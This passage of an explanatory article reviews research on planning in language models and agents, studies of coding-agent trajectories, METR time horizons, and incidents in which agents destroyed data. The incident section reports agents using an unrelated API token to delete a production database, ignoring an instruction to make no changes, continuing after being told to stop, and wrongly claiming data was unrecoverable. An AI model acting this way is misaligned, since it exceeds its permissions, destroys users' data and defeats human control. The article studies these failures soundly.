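The model also combined two methods to add 36 and 59. One group of features estimated that the sum was near 92. Another used a memorised fact, that numbers ending in 6 and 9 have a sum ending in 5. Together they gave 95. The model used the same fact in a problem that didn't look like arithmetic, predicting the year in a journal citation, where it had to add the volume number to a date. When the researchers replaced the features for "6 + 9" with those for "9 + 9", the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998.

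When asked how it had added 36 and 59, the model described the familiar method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. The researchers found no sign of this method in the features. They suggest that the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training data, and separately learned to do the addition.

All these cases are a biased sample. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gives a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that they chose their examples from the successes.

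### How many models plan a rhyme

In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) gave the carrot line to Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with about 2 billion parameters. It wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." The model improvised this rhyme, which was much like the one Claude planned. The researchers found no features that represented "habit" early and influenced the words leading up to it. Features for the sound of the rhyme and for compulsion combined only when the model reached the last word.

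The same model sometimes planned when it wrote code. One program had to sort pairs by their second item and needed a "1" to select it. Features for the "1" were already active several tokens earlier, when the model wrote a comma. When the researchers suppressed those features, the model closed the bracket instead, and the program failed its test. The model improvised other code, sometimes within the same task.

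In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) reached a much broader conclusion, calling this kind of planning universal after steering 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Steering at the end of the first line made most models write the new rhyme about as often as they normally rhymed correctly. However, steering at the line break had a strong effect in only two, Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B. In the others, steering worked mainly on the last word of the first line.

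Steering the last word of the previous line is weaker evidence of planning. If that word is "pain" and the researchers make its activations resemble those of "sick", they have effectively given the model a different word to rhyme with. The model's rhyme would change even if it used that word only near the end of its own line, without planning ahead.

Maar and colleagues have better evidence from another test. They removed the first line and the rhyming word at the end of the second, then asked the model to finish the second line again. It chose a word with the intended rhyme more often than chance, so the earlier words in the line led towards that rhyme. The plan could still be short, shaping only the last few words.

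Hanna and Ameisen found little planning of whole lines in Qwen-3 models with up to 14 billion parameters. Near the end of the second line, these models retrieved the rhyme sound from the first. Steering the larger models toward a new rhyme produced it about 40% of the time, compared with up to about 60% for ordinary rhymes. But the words they wrote under steering made the new rhyme no easier to reach than the original words did.

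The Qwen models did plan over shorter distances. To complete "Someone who handles financial records is", a model has to choose "an" before it writes "accountant". Features for "accountant" helped it choose "an", and suppressing them made that choice less likely. Only the model with 14 billion parameters planned this way consistently.

Ma and Rui (2026) show in *Where's the Plan?* how much probing alone can mislead. In large models from three families, their probes could predict the coming rhyme from activations at the line break. They then patched in activations from a prompt with a different rhyme and counted how often the model switched to that rhyme.

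| Model | Switched after patching the last word of the first line | Switched after patching the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |

At the line break, the three largest models all had information about the rhyme, but only Gemma-3-27B used it from there. The percentages are rough, since they come from 20 samples for each of five pairs of prompts. Size can't be the whole explanation, because the Llama model is more than twice as large as Gemma-3-27B and didn't do the same.

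The disagreement is partly about what to call planning. All these models can take account of a rhyme before writing it, but researchers have found clear evidence of a choice stored at the line break in only a few. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that ordinary training gives models little reason to plan, because a model predicts each word of text that someone else has already written. Even if the model would have prepared badly for a later word, the training text supplies the right preparation. Reinforcement learning makes a model continue from its own earlier choices, which might encourage planning. That would matter for agents, but Hanna and Ameisen's experiments don't test it.

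### Networks that play games

Some of the clearest internal models of an environment come from networks trained on games. Ma and Rui describe earlier work in which a transformer trained on the board game Othello developed a representation of the board. When researchers altered this representation, the network predicted different moves.

Similar evidence comes from a network that plays a game like Sokoban, pushing boxes onto targets. *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026) lists the main findings. Probes could read from the network what it would do several moves later. Its plans grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and it revised them when a route was blocked.

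These networks show that training can produce an internal model or a plan that nobody programmed, but not that a language-model agent has one for the system it works on. A game network practises a single game with fixed rules, while a coding agent works with many kinds of software and often can't see the whole state. The box-pushing network also wasn't a language model, and it could refine its plan over several rounds of internal calculation before each move.

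### Agents that choose the worse action

Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Represented but Not Used*, looked inside three language models while they worked as agents. In one task, the agent had to cross a grid of 25 cells within 24 steps. It could see only the cells next to it and had to remember those it had already seen. Qwen2.5-7B reached the goal in 13% of runs and Qwen2.5-32B in 58%, and both often went back and forth between the same cells.

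The researchers trained a probe to read how far from the goal each possible move would leave the agent, given the obstacles found so far. They then compared the move the probe ranked best with the one the agent chose.

| | Grid | Simulated online shopping |
|---|---|---|
| Probe identified the better action, agent chose a worse one | 34–58% of decisions | 40–44% of decisions |
| Agent chose the better action, probe did not identify it | 0.1–1.8% of decisions | 8–13% of decisions |

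The agent seems to predict a consequence without using the prediction, much as Qwen3-8B moved files it could correctly identify as locked. But the researchers trained the grid probe on the right answers for 1,200 maps, so the probe may have computed part of the answer itself from information about the obstacles, even if the agent never compared the moves. The probe did succeed where the agent needed a detour, so it wasn't just measuring the straight-line distance to the goal.

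Steering the agents along the probe's learned direction had small and inconsistent effects. Luo and colleagues then tried another direction, based on how the activations changed when an action's value changed, for instance because a cell became blocked. This affected the agents' choices more reliably. Using it to correct Qwen2.5-32B raised its average shopping score from 0.358 to 0.452 out of 1. A failed intervention therefore doesn't prove that a model doesn't use a fact, because the researcher may have changed the wrong part of the activations.

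An agent can also write a plan and then be less influenced by it as it acts. *Plans Fade Fast* (2026) replaced agents' written plans in simulated household tasks and measured the effect on the agents' activations. The effect was about a quarter as large at the second action as at the first. By then the agent had seen the result of its first action, which may have been more useful than the plan, so the drop doesn't necessarily mean that the agent had stopped following the plan.

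### Decisions made before the reasoning

An agent's reasoning trace might lead to its decision or justify one it has already reached. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether two small reasoning models would call a tool. Before the models had written any reasoning, the probes scored above 0.9 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

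The researchers then steered the models towards or away from calling a tool. At the strongest settings, this reversed between 11% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model, the test and the direction. Steering in an unrelated direction reversed no decisions.

In one example, a user asked Qwen3-4B to play the song "Baby Shark", but the model's only tool set the volume. Without steering, the model explained that it couldn't play music. When researchers steered it towards using the tool, its reasoning supported that decision. It reasoned that the user wanted the song and the volume tool was available, so it should set the volume to 100.

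This doesn't show that the decision was final before the reasoning began. The researchers kept steering the model while it wrote, so they may have influenced the reasoning itself. The early signal could also have been a tendency that the model would sometimes have overridden.

Other models seem to decide later. In *Why2Speak* (2026), probes did little better than guessing from the text alone until three-quarters of the way through the reasoning. Their score then rose from below 0.7 to 0.98 by the end. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) reports that steering before the reasoning changed the answers of ordinary chat models but had almost no effect on GPT-OSS 20B, a model trained to reason.

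The difficulty of the choice probably matters too. According to *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026), early activations can reveal the answer to a simple problem, but when a problem has several dependent steps, the answer may become readable only in the last step or two of the reasoning. A model can quickly recognise that it has no tool for playing music, but it may need to write out its reasoning to work out whether a file is locked after several changes. That would explain why swapping the traces changed what the agents did in the file experiment.

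A trace can therefore do useful work in one case and justify an earlier choice in another.

### From a planned word to a live system

In the rhyme experiments, the planned word came about eight tokens after the line break, and the model could make its plan succeed by writing the word. An agent can't make a database change succeed just by writing the script, because the result also depends on the data and any other programs that use the database. Planning to write "rabbit" shows that a model can hold a goal and work towards it, but it doesn't require predicting anything about the world outside the model.

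The grid experiment is closer, because an obstacle blocks the agent whatever it intends. But the grid is tiny, and the agent can usually undo a bad move by stepping back, unlike an agent that has deleted a column.

To test this directly, a researcher would take an agent that normally makes a backup first and look for activations that represent the coming loss of the column. The researcher would change them to no longer represent a loss and see whether the agent skipped the backup. The run would have to continue after that, since the agent might still make the backup a few steps later. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) makes a similar point about models that play against each other, where changing one action changes the history on which every later decision is based.

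None of these experiments tests planning on a live system, and most use small open models because outsiders can't record the activations of the leading commercial ones. Hanna and Ameisen found that planning improved with model size in the Qwen-3 family, so stronger agents may well look further ahead, but how far they foresee the effects of their commands is still unknown.

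## What records of long agent runs show

Researchers can study agents built on the leading commercial models by reading records of their runs, even without access to the models' internals. Several groups have compared thousands of trajectories from coding agents to see how successful runs differ from failed ones.

### Small fixes that no agent found

Mehtiyev and Assunção (2026), in *Beyond Resolution Rates*, studied 9,374 trajectories from 19 agents, which together used 14 models and eight harnesses. Each agent attempted all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, with a few gaps. There were 29 tasks that every agent solved and 55 that no agent solved.

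Twelve of those 55 tasks looked easy. In each, the developers' fix changed at most ten lines in one file, and the engineers who checked the benchmark had estimated that the task would take less than an hour. Mehtiyev and Assunção read the best agents' runs and found that the agents had opened the right file in all 12 tasks and edited it in ten.

They attribute ten of the failures to poor architectural judgment, meaning the agent changed the wrong part of the program or misjudged how much to change. In another task, the agent wrote a correct fix and then abandoned it. In the last task, it didn't know the right commands in TeX, a typesetting language.

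One of the ten concerns Matplotlib, a library for drawing charts. On high-resolution screens, Matplotlib doubles a figure's resolution and keeps the original value separately. When a program saved a figure, it saved the doubled value, so the resolution doubled again each time someone reloaded the file, from 200 to 400 to 800. The developers added three lines to save the original value instead. The best agent spent 61 steps trying to prevent the doubling and edited four files that control the display, which was the wrong place to fix it. But it had worked out the cause of the bug, so it doesn't seem to have been copying blindly.

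Some of the 12 tasks may be unsolved because the tasks themselves are faulty. OpenAI's engineers found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 hard tasks they examined in this benchmark, including tests that reject correct fixes. Mehtiyev and Assunção also judged each failure against the developers' own fix, so a reasonable fix in a different place would look like poor judgment by the agent.

### Habits that go with success

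For each of the 19 agents, failed runs were longer than successful ones, by 14% to 112%. Task difficulty could explain this without agents losing their way in long runs, because agents take more steps on harder tasks and also fail them more often. When Mehtiyev and Assunção compared different agents on the same task, the successful runs were longer, averaging 44.0 steps against 39.6 for failed runs.

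How an agent uses its steps matters more than how many it takes. On one Django task, two agents with the same harness took 37 and 36 actions. The one using Claude 4 Sonnet read the code, reproduced the bug, made a single edit and tested it several times. The one using GPT-4 found the right file but edited it repeatedly, made 28 syntax errors and never ran the project's tests.

| Habit | Correlation with the share of tasks solved |
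|---|---|
| Making the first edit later | +0.68 |
| Spending more of the first ten steps on edits | −0.78 |
| Spending more of the run on testing | +0.50 |

Differences in model quality could explain these correlations. The 19 agents range from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5, and a newer model may both read more before editing and write better code. Nobody tested whether a hasty agent would do better if it were made to wait before editing. Task difficulty can't explain the correlations, because the agents attempted the same tasks. One agent, which used ByteDance's Doubao model, was an exception to the pattern, solving 78.5% of the tasks while spending only 0.1% of its steps on testing.

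Mehtiyev and Assunção looked at six agents more closely and found that the agents' habits hardly changed with the size of the fix. Claude 3 Opus started editing immediately on every task, while an agent using Claude 4 Sonnet always waited until about the tenth step. They conclude that agents apply a fixed strategy whatever the task demands, which would support the pattern-matching account.

The comparison is too crude to establish that. The number of lines a fix will need is unknown when the agent starts, and the 12 unsolved tasks show that it is a poor guide to difficulty. The study also measured early behaviour only over the first ten steps, so it would have missed an agent that read for 15 steps on one task and 40 on another.

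### Giving an agent a plan

Researchers can test whether agents follow routines by giving them a different routine and observing what they do. In *From Plan to Action*, Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) did this with SWE-agent, a harness whose standing instructions contain a four-phase plan: read the code to find the bug, write a test that reproduces it, patch the code, and validate the patch with tests. They collected 21,120 trajectories from four models under eight versions of the plan.

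They score each run on three fractions:

Coverage = planned phases the agent carried out / phases in the plan

Order = the most phases that first appear in the planned order / phases in the plan

Fidelity = phases in the plan / (phases in the plan + other kinds of phase the agent added)

Compliance = (coverage × order × fidelity)^(1/3)

An agent that writes the test before reading the code, but otherwise keeps to the plan, scores 1, ¾ and 1, for a compliance of 0.91. An agent that only reads and patches scores ½, ½ and 1, for a compliance of 0.63. Skipping a phase therefore lowers two of the three scores. Compliance also falls when an agent does useful extra work, such as running the project's existing tests.

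The four models departed from the plan in different ways. The last column of the table gives their average coverage when the harness repeated the plan every five steps.

| Model | Usual behaviour under the standard plan | Coverage with reminders: solved runs / unsolved runs |
|---|---|---|
| Devstral-small | Follows all four phases in order and adds others | 0.99 / 0.97 |
| GPT-5 mini | Often skips the reproducing test, mainly on easier tasks | 0.71 / 0.75 |
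| DeepSeek-V3 | Adds almost nothing, but often skips or reorders phases | 0.81 / 0.80 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Complies least | 0.61 / 0.28 |

Even with constant reminders, then, three of the four models left out roughly a fifth of the phases or more.

The agents also had their own routines. With no plan in the instructions, Devstral-small still went through most of the four phases, while the DeepSeek models usually went straight from reading to patching. When the plan said to patch first and write the reproducing test second, Devstral-small often wrote the test first anyway. Liu and colleagues think agents override a poor order in favour of one that works better, but a model that keeps the same order whatever it is told could equally be repeating its training. The evidence for adaptation is stronger for GPT-5 mini, which wrote reproducing tests more often when the task was hard.

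### Whether following the plan helps

Successful runs complied with the plan significantly more than failed runs for only two of the four models, Devstral-small and DeepSeek-R1, so the figures from Liu and colleagues don't fully support their claim that following the plan helps all four. For GPT-5 mini, failed runs complied slightly more, though chance could explain the difference. A failure can also cause low compliance. Under several of the altered plans, DeepSeek-R1 kept writing its commands in the wrong format until the harness ended the run, so those runs covered few phases and did not solve the task.

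Changing the plan is better evidence, because the researchers controlled it.

| Change to the plan | What happened to success |
|---|---|
| Remove it entirely | Fell for all four models, slightly for Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini and most for DeepSeek-R1 |
| Remove the reproducing test | Fell for all four; DeepSeek-R1 wrote malformed commands on 349 of 497 tasks |
| Remove validation | Fell sharply for GPT-5 mini, slightly for DeepSeek-V3 |
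| Run the existing tests at the start and end | Fell slightly for Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini, more for DeepSeek-V3 |
| Patch before writing the reproducing test | Fell moderately for Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini; almost unchanged for DeepSeek-V3 |
| Repeat the plan every five steps | Rose for all four |

Having a plan causes agents to solve more tasks. Following the plan's phases is also associated with success, but it is much less clear that following them is the cause. The two DeepSeek models skipped and reordered phases, yet their success rates fell the most when the plan was removed. Reminders of the plan raised every model's success rate, but only DeepSeek-V3 followed the plan more closely as a result. Perhaps the plan mainly keeps the model's attention on the repair, as Liu and colleagues suggest.

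The plan sometimes did harm. On tasks that a model solved only without the plan, the model using the plan had typically written a faulty test to reproduce the bug, then repeatedly patched the code to satisfy that test. Without the plan, it skipped the test and fixed the bug. After repeated runs, each model still had between 4 and 16 such tasks. Liu and colleagues suspect contamination in these cases, since a model that has memorized a fix doesn't need to reproduce the bug.

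### Reaching the right code and losing it

Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Coherence Collapse*, looked for the stage at which runs fail. Most of them work at AWS AI Labs. They analysed 16,758 trajectories from seven models and three harnesses, comparing the files and functions each agent opened and edited with those in the developers' fix. For editing, for example, they calculated

|*H*\* ∩ *H*| / |*H*\*|,

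where *H*\* is the set of functions the developers changed and *H* is the set the agent changed. A run fails at the first stage where this share is below one half. If the agent passes every stage and its patch is still wrong, the problem lies in the code it wrote.

The table shows GPT-5's failures on two benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and PolyBench Verified, which has 382 tasks in four programming languages.

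| Where the run failed | SWE-bench Verified (163 failures) | PolyBench Verified (208 failures) |
|---|---|---|
| Didn't open the right files | 6.7% | 18.8% |
| Didn't read the right functions | 4.3% | 41.3% |
| Edited the wrong functions | 20.9% | 8.7% |
| Edited the right functions incorrectly | 68.1% | 31.2% |

The other four strong models had similar results on SWE-bench Verified, with 65–69% of their failures in the last row. Kim and colleagues conclude that finding the code is no longer the main obstacle. But on PolyBench, GPT-5 usually failed before reading the right functions. The SWE-bench projects are very well known, and an agent has much less searching to do in a project it knows, so the conclusion may not apply to a company's private code.

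They then sorted the 914 SWE-bench failures in which an agent using SWE-agent had edited the right functions. The largest group, 39.7%, they call coherence collapse, because the agent abandons or damages its own progress. It has two forms:

- In 266 runs, the agent edited the right file at least three times and kept none of the edits.
- In 97 runs, it wrote something that resembled the developers' fix and later overwrote or spoiled it.

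GPT-5 shows the first form in a Django task about two-digit years in dates. It found the right file and changed the code at turns 22 and 28. At turns 34 and 42 it tried to replace lines that its earlier edits had altered, and both commands failed. It then gave up on the file and submitted a change to an unrelated part of Django. This looks like poor state tracking, since the agent was relying on an outdated version of a file that only it had changed.

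The second form is more surprising because the agent already had the answer or something close to it, but there are few clear cases. Of the 97 intermediate edits, 25 nearly matched the developers' fix and five matched it exactly. Those five all passed when Kim and colleagues ran the benchmark's tests, so agents certainly destroyed a correct fix in five of the 914 runs. The rest of the 39.7% depends on rules about overlapping text, and the share ranged from 36% to 56% when the researchers adjusted the thresholds.

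Those five runs would have succeeded if the harness had saved every edit that passed the tests. But those tests are the benchmark's hidden ones, which an agent fixing a new bug wouldn't have.

Long histories don't seem to cause the second form, which made up 10–11% of the failures in short and long runs alike. The first form rose from 10.5% in the shortest quarter of runs to 52.9% in the longest, but this doesn't show that long runs confuse agents, because repeatedly redoing edits also makes a run longer.

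In some failed runs, the agent acknowledges a problem and continues anyway, like the agents that noted a missing payment check and then sent the money. For *Strained Coherence*, Pandya, Zhang and Lyu (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 read 44 runs of a smaller Qwen model and mark places where the agent did this. The marked runs failed 94% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. However, Claude read each run to the end, so later signs of failure may have influenced what it marked.

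### How long a task agents can finish

Despite these failures, agents now finish much longer tasks than they could a few years ago. The best-known measure comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task it is expected to complete half the time. Task length is the time a human expert needs, and the agent usually works several times faster.

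METR runs each agent six times on each of more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It then fits a curve that can be written as

probability of success = σ(*β* ln(*h* / *t*)),

where *t* is the human time, *h* is the 50% horizon, *β* sets how steeply success falls and σ is the function from the probe formula. When *t* equals *h*, the logarithm is zero and the probability is one half.

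| Model | Release | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | About 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | About 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | Added by METR in May 2026 | At least 16 hours |

The highest time-horizon estimates are very uncertain. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. METR needs tasks that a model fails as well as tasks it solves to estimate its horizon, and the best models had begun to solve METR's hardest tasks. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks.

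A tenfold increase in the time a task takes humans doesn't always add the same difficulty for AI models. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take humans 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI models. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier for them than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks.

An agent's time horizon is far shorter if it has to be more reliable. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a forum thread, gives METR's original figures for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at a 50% success rate and 25 minutes at 80%. If GPT-5 had the same small chance of a fatal error in every minute of work, as in the simplest compounding-error formula, its 80% horizon would be about 44 minutes. The shorter measured horizon suggests that success depends heavily on which task the agent gets. METR's own breakdown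 supports this. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models kept improving on tasks where software can check the answer but were weaker on tasks that need judgment. When asked to design new tests for AI models, they produced none that METR's staff considered useful. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues, from data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally, that agents manage far shorter tasks in real work than METR's chart implies.

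Security tests show similar progress. In an April 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute, a model completed a 32-step task on a simulated computer network for the first time.

### When feedback can replace foresight

An agent can finish a 16-hour task or a 32-step one without thinking many steps ahead if it can see the result of each step and try again.

Suppose an agent never looks beyond its next command and picks the right one only half the time. It can tell when a command has failed, and may try up to ten times at each step. It then has a 99.9% chance (1 − 0.5¹⁰) of getting through one step and a 97% chance of getting through 32. With a single attempt per step, it would finish all 32 about once in four billion runs. If only one of the 32 steps is limited to a single attempt, its chance of finishing drops from 97% to slightly under half.

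Most of METR's tasks allow second attempts. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's own list of ways its tasks differ from real work, which includes that they are scored automatically and that very few penalize mistakes. METR's typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem. An agent has to keep track of what it has already tried, but it can learn most consequences of an action by taking it and seeing what happens.

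Some agents depend on feedback. When Liu and colleagues removed validation from the plan, GPT-5 mini's success fell sharply because it submitted wrong patches that it would otherwise have tested and corrected. Other agents seem to need feedback less. METR says agents often write code in one go where a person would write and revise, and the Doubao agent solved most of its tasks with almost no testing. Their scores can't show whether those agents worked out what their code would do or remembered code that worked.

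Feedback also helps only if the agent can interpret it. GPT-4 kept making syntax errors on the Django task even though the harness reported them. The agents that patched code to satisfy a faulty test received feedback on every attempt, and it led them further from a correct solution. Using an error message well takes some reasoning about causes, even if the agent predicted nothing beforehand.

A pass or fail result doesn't show any of this. METR's staff check suspicious runs for cheating, which removes some false successes, but a run without cheating can still succeed by luck. Kim and colleagues mention that other researchers call this a "Lucky Pass".

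Records of agent runs can show when feedback would have come too late. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) marks three points in each of 1,794 runs by coding agents on command-line tasks: the decisive error, the point after which the agent can't recover, and the first visible sign of failure. Feedback can replace foresight only if the visible sign comes while the agent can still recover. When an agent breaks a function, a test usually fails while the agent can still restore the old code. If the shop's agent runs a faulty copying script without a backup, the decisive error is also the point after which it can't recover, and the first visible sign may be a customer's missing phone number the next morning.

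## Accidents in which agents destroyed data

Several companies and programmers reported in 2025 and 2026 that an agent had deleted live data. These reports show what agents do outside a test. But most come from people who had just lost their work, and the reports leave out much of what a researcher would need to explain the agent's choice.

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental businesses use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. On 24 April 2026 a coding agent deleted its production database, the live one that its customers relied on. The agent was Cursor, a commercial coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and the database was on the servers of Railway, a hosting company. The founder of PocketOS, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, a post from the following day, gives this sequence:

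1. The agent was doing a routine job in the staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing, and found that some login details didn't match.
2. It decided to fix this by deleting a Railway volume, which is a virtual disk.
3. It looked for an API token, a string of characters that lets a program send commands to Railway. It found one in a file unrelated to its job. Crane had created the token for adding and removing web addresses.
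4. It sent Railway one command, `volumeDelete`, with the token and the volume's ID.

Railway's server accepted the token and deleted the volume, which held the production database, without asking for confirmation. Crane says the deletion took nine seconds and also removed the backups, because Railway stored them on the same volume. The newest backup he could restore was three months old. The next morning, customers came to collect rental cars, and the rental businesses had no record of these customers. Crane spent the day helping to reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

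Crane posted on 27 April that Railway had recovered the data, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) describes the recovery as apparently complete. In Railway's account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Mahmoud Abdelwahab explains that the deletion had only made the backups look unavailable on the customer's dashboard. Railway also keeps separate off-site copies in case of disaster. Abdelwahab doesn't say which copy Railway restored.

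Railway's chief executive had replied to Crane that such a deletion shouldn't be possible. The company then changed its API to delay every deletion by 48 hours so that the customer can undo it. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic when it reported the recovery.

### What the agent could have checked

The agent needed several facts to predict what its command would do. It could have looked some of them up, but Railway's design hid others.

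| Fact | Could the agent have found it? |
|---|---|
| The volume held production data | Probably, by looking up the volume's ID before deleting it |
| Deleting a volume also deletes its backups | Yes, according to Crane, who quotes a line to this effect from Railway's documentation |
| A token made for managing web addresses could delete a database | Not easily; Crane didn't know either, and says nothing warned him when he created it |
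| A deletion through the API took effect at once | Not by analogy with the dashboard, which allowed 48 hours to undo one |
| Crane didn't want anything deleted | Yes, by asking him |

The fourth fact could have misled even a careful agent. An agent that knew Railway mainly from its dashboard could reasonably have expected to have two days to reverse a mistake, which would excuse some confidence that the deletion was reversible. But it should still have found out what was on the disk, and if it had asked Crane, it wouldn't have needed to know the other facts.

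The agent did connect some of its actions. Railway's server would have rejected the command to delete the volume without a token, so the agent found one. The deletion was also safe only if nobody needed the data, but no computer checked that, and the agent doesn't seem to have checked either. So an agent can work out how to reach a goal without working out what damage its actions will do.

The goal itself may have been familiar. Deleting a broken test resource and creating a new one is a common and usually harmless fix. In *Volume Removal By Integrated AI Agent*, a Railway customer, johanstivenrengifo, describes a similar case in which an agent asked to analyse a connection error deleted the database and set up an empty one. Nobody has verified the complaint, which is a few lines long, but it is consistent with an agent applying a standard repair without considering how a database in use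 differs from a test resource.

One bad choice did so much damage because PocketOS's Railway token had broad permissions. Crane says that every Railway token was in effect a master key. Abdelwahab replies that Railway offers narrower tokens, and that PocketOS's had the widest access because the process for creating one didn't make the options clear. But most of the access levels he lists limit where a token works, not which commands it allows. If Crane needed the token to manage his live site's addresses, one restricted to production might still have let the agent delete the production volume.

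On this evidence, the agent mainly failed to check, and the token and the immediate deletion turned that failure into a disaster. It is harder to say whether the agent could have predicted the result if it had stopped to think, because the only evidence of what it expected is what it wrote afterwards.

### Folders that led somewhere else

In September 2026 another developer reported that Claude Code had destroyed 48,218 files in 103 seconds. According to TechRadar's *'I broke something'*, the agent was told to make eleven repairs to software for analysing stock-options data. It was supposed to copy the relevant files, work on the copies, test the repairs and leave the originals alone. Ten repairs went well. The last involved rebuilding a "mirror", a copy of the project used for testing.

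According to *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов* (Antipov, 2026), the agent then found that the existing script couldn't update the mirror in place, so it wrote its own script to delete the old copy first. The old copy contained 614 junctions, which are Windows folders that look ordinary but lead to other folders elsewhere on the disk. These junctions led to the developer's live files. The script left the junctions themselves in place but followed them and deleted the files they led to.

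The script deleted 55,550 files, according to its log. Of these, 7,332 belonged to the old mirror, and the developer identified the other 48,218 as live files. The script also destroyed most of the project's local Git data, the record of earlier versions that programmers normally use to restore lost files. An index of 7,221 file names survived, but not the contents. The developer admitted he had no up-to-date copy on another server. By the time the agent told him, "Craig — stop and read this. I broke something," the script had already finished.

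Centrum.cz's *AI dostala přístup k počítači* reports that the script was meant not to follow symbolic links, another kind of pointer to a file or folder, but a junction is not a symbolic link, so the safeguard didn't catch it. If this is right, the agent had allowed for this kind of accident but got a fact about Windows wrong. That would be a failure of prediction, unlike the PocketOS deletion, in which the agent seems to have taken no precautions.

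Refusing to follow symbolic links is a common precaution in deletion scripts, so the agent may have copied it along with the rest of a familiar script, without considering whether anything else in this mirror led out of it. The finished script would look the same if the agent had reasoned about the links.

Checking would have been harder than it sounds, because a file reached through a junction appears under the junction's path. A list of files to delete would therefore have seemed to include only files inside the mirror. The agent would have had to find out where each folder led, or test the script on a scrap folder containing a junction. It could also have avoided the need to check by renaming the old mirror and building the new one beside it, which would have left no damage to undo.

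Missing information played a smaller part, since Microsoft documents how junctions work and the agent could have inspected the folders. A line in the project's instructions saying that the mirror led back to live files would still have helped, and tighter permissions might have too. Antipov points out that Claude Code has a sandbox that restricts which files its commands can reach, but that on Windows it works only with WSL2, an add-on that runs Linux. Even a sandbox would have protected only files outside the folders the agent was allowed to change.

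All of this depends on the developer's word. The figures come from a log he described in a since-deleted Reddit post. Antipov found no independent confirmation of how much the developer lost, and TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* calls the deletion alleged. DonanımHaber's *Yapay zeka, bir geliştiricinin tüm çalışmasını sildi* reports no definite figure for how many files he recovered. Coverage in at least five languages adds little support, because all the articles rely on the same post. For instance, SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* summarises TechRadar.

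### A failed clean-up and an ignored instruction

In August 2026, an agent deleted a developer's home directory while testing a safeguard against accidental deletion. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* reports that Sebastien Guillemot had asked Claude for a script to clear up temporary files. Claude Opus 4.8 tested whether the script would recognise certain folders as too dangerous to delete, including Guillemot's home directory, which held all his work. The script recognised them, but the test's cleanup step then deleted the folder named in a variable that was still set to the home directory.

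The agent had recognized the danger and written a test for it, but it lost track of what one variable contained at one line of its own program. This kind of state tracking was also difficult for models when researchers asked them to predict a program's intermediate values. Guillemot recovered most of his data from other records.

In the best-known earlier case, in July 2025, a software investor named Jason Lemkin was building an app with an agent from Replit, an online programming service, and had told it to make no further changes. By his account, the agent deleted his live database anyway and told him it couldn't be restored, but he then restored it. Replit's chief executive apologised, and the company began to separate test databases from live ones.

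Lemkin had given the agent the instruction himself, so missing information probably doesn't explain his loss, although a harness can drop an instruction from a long conversation. If the agent still had the instruction, it either ignored it or didn't connect it with the command it was about to run. Replit's change dealt with permissions, since an agent building an unfinished app didn't need to alter live data. The agent also gave a wrong answer about restoring the database because it didn't check. This was a separate failure, and it could have done more harm than the deletion if Lemkin had believed the answer.

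TechRadar describes a similar case from February 2026. Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, tried an agent called OpenClaw on a small test inbox, where it behaved well. In her real inbox, it began deleting and archiving hundreds of emails and continued after she told it to stop.

### Whether the accidents show mimicry

In *Dario Amodei, hype, AI safety, and the explosion of vibe-coded AI disasters*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI industry, considers the PocketOS deletion unsurprising in a system that "mimics data without truly understanding what was asked of it." This is a version of the pattern-matching account. He adds that agents often but not always follow the rules in their instructions, and that nobody should trust a system that can't be relied on to follow its own rules.

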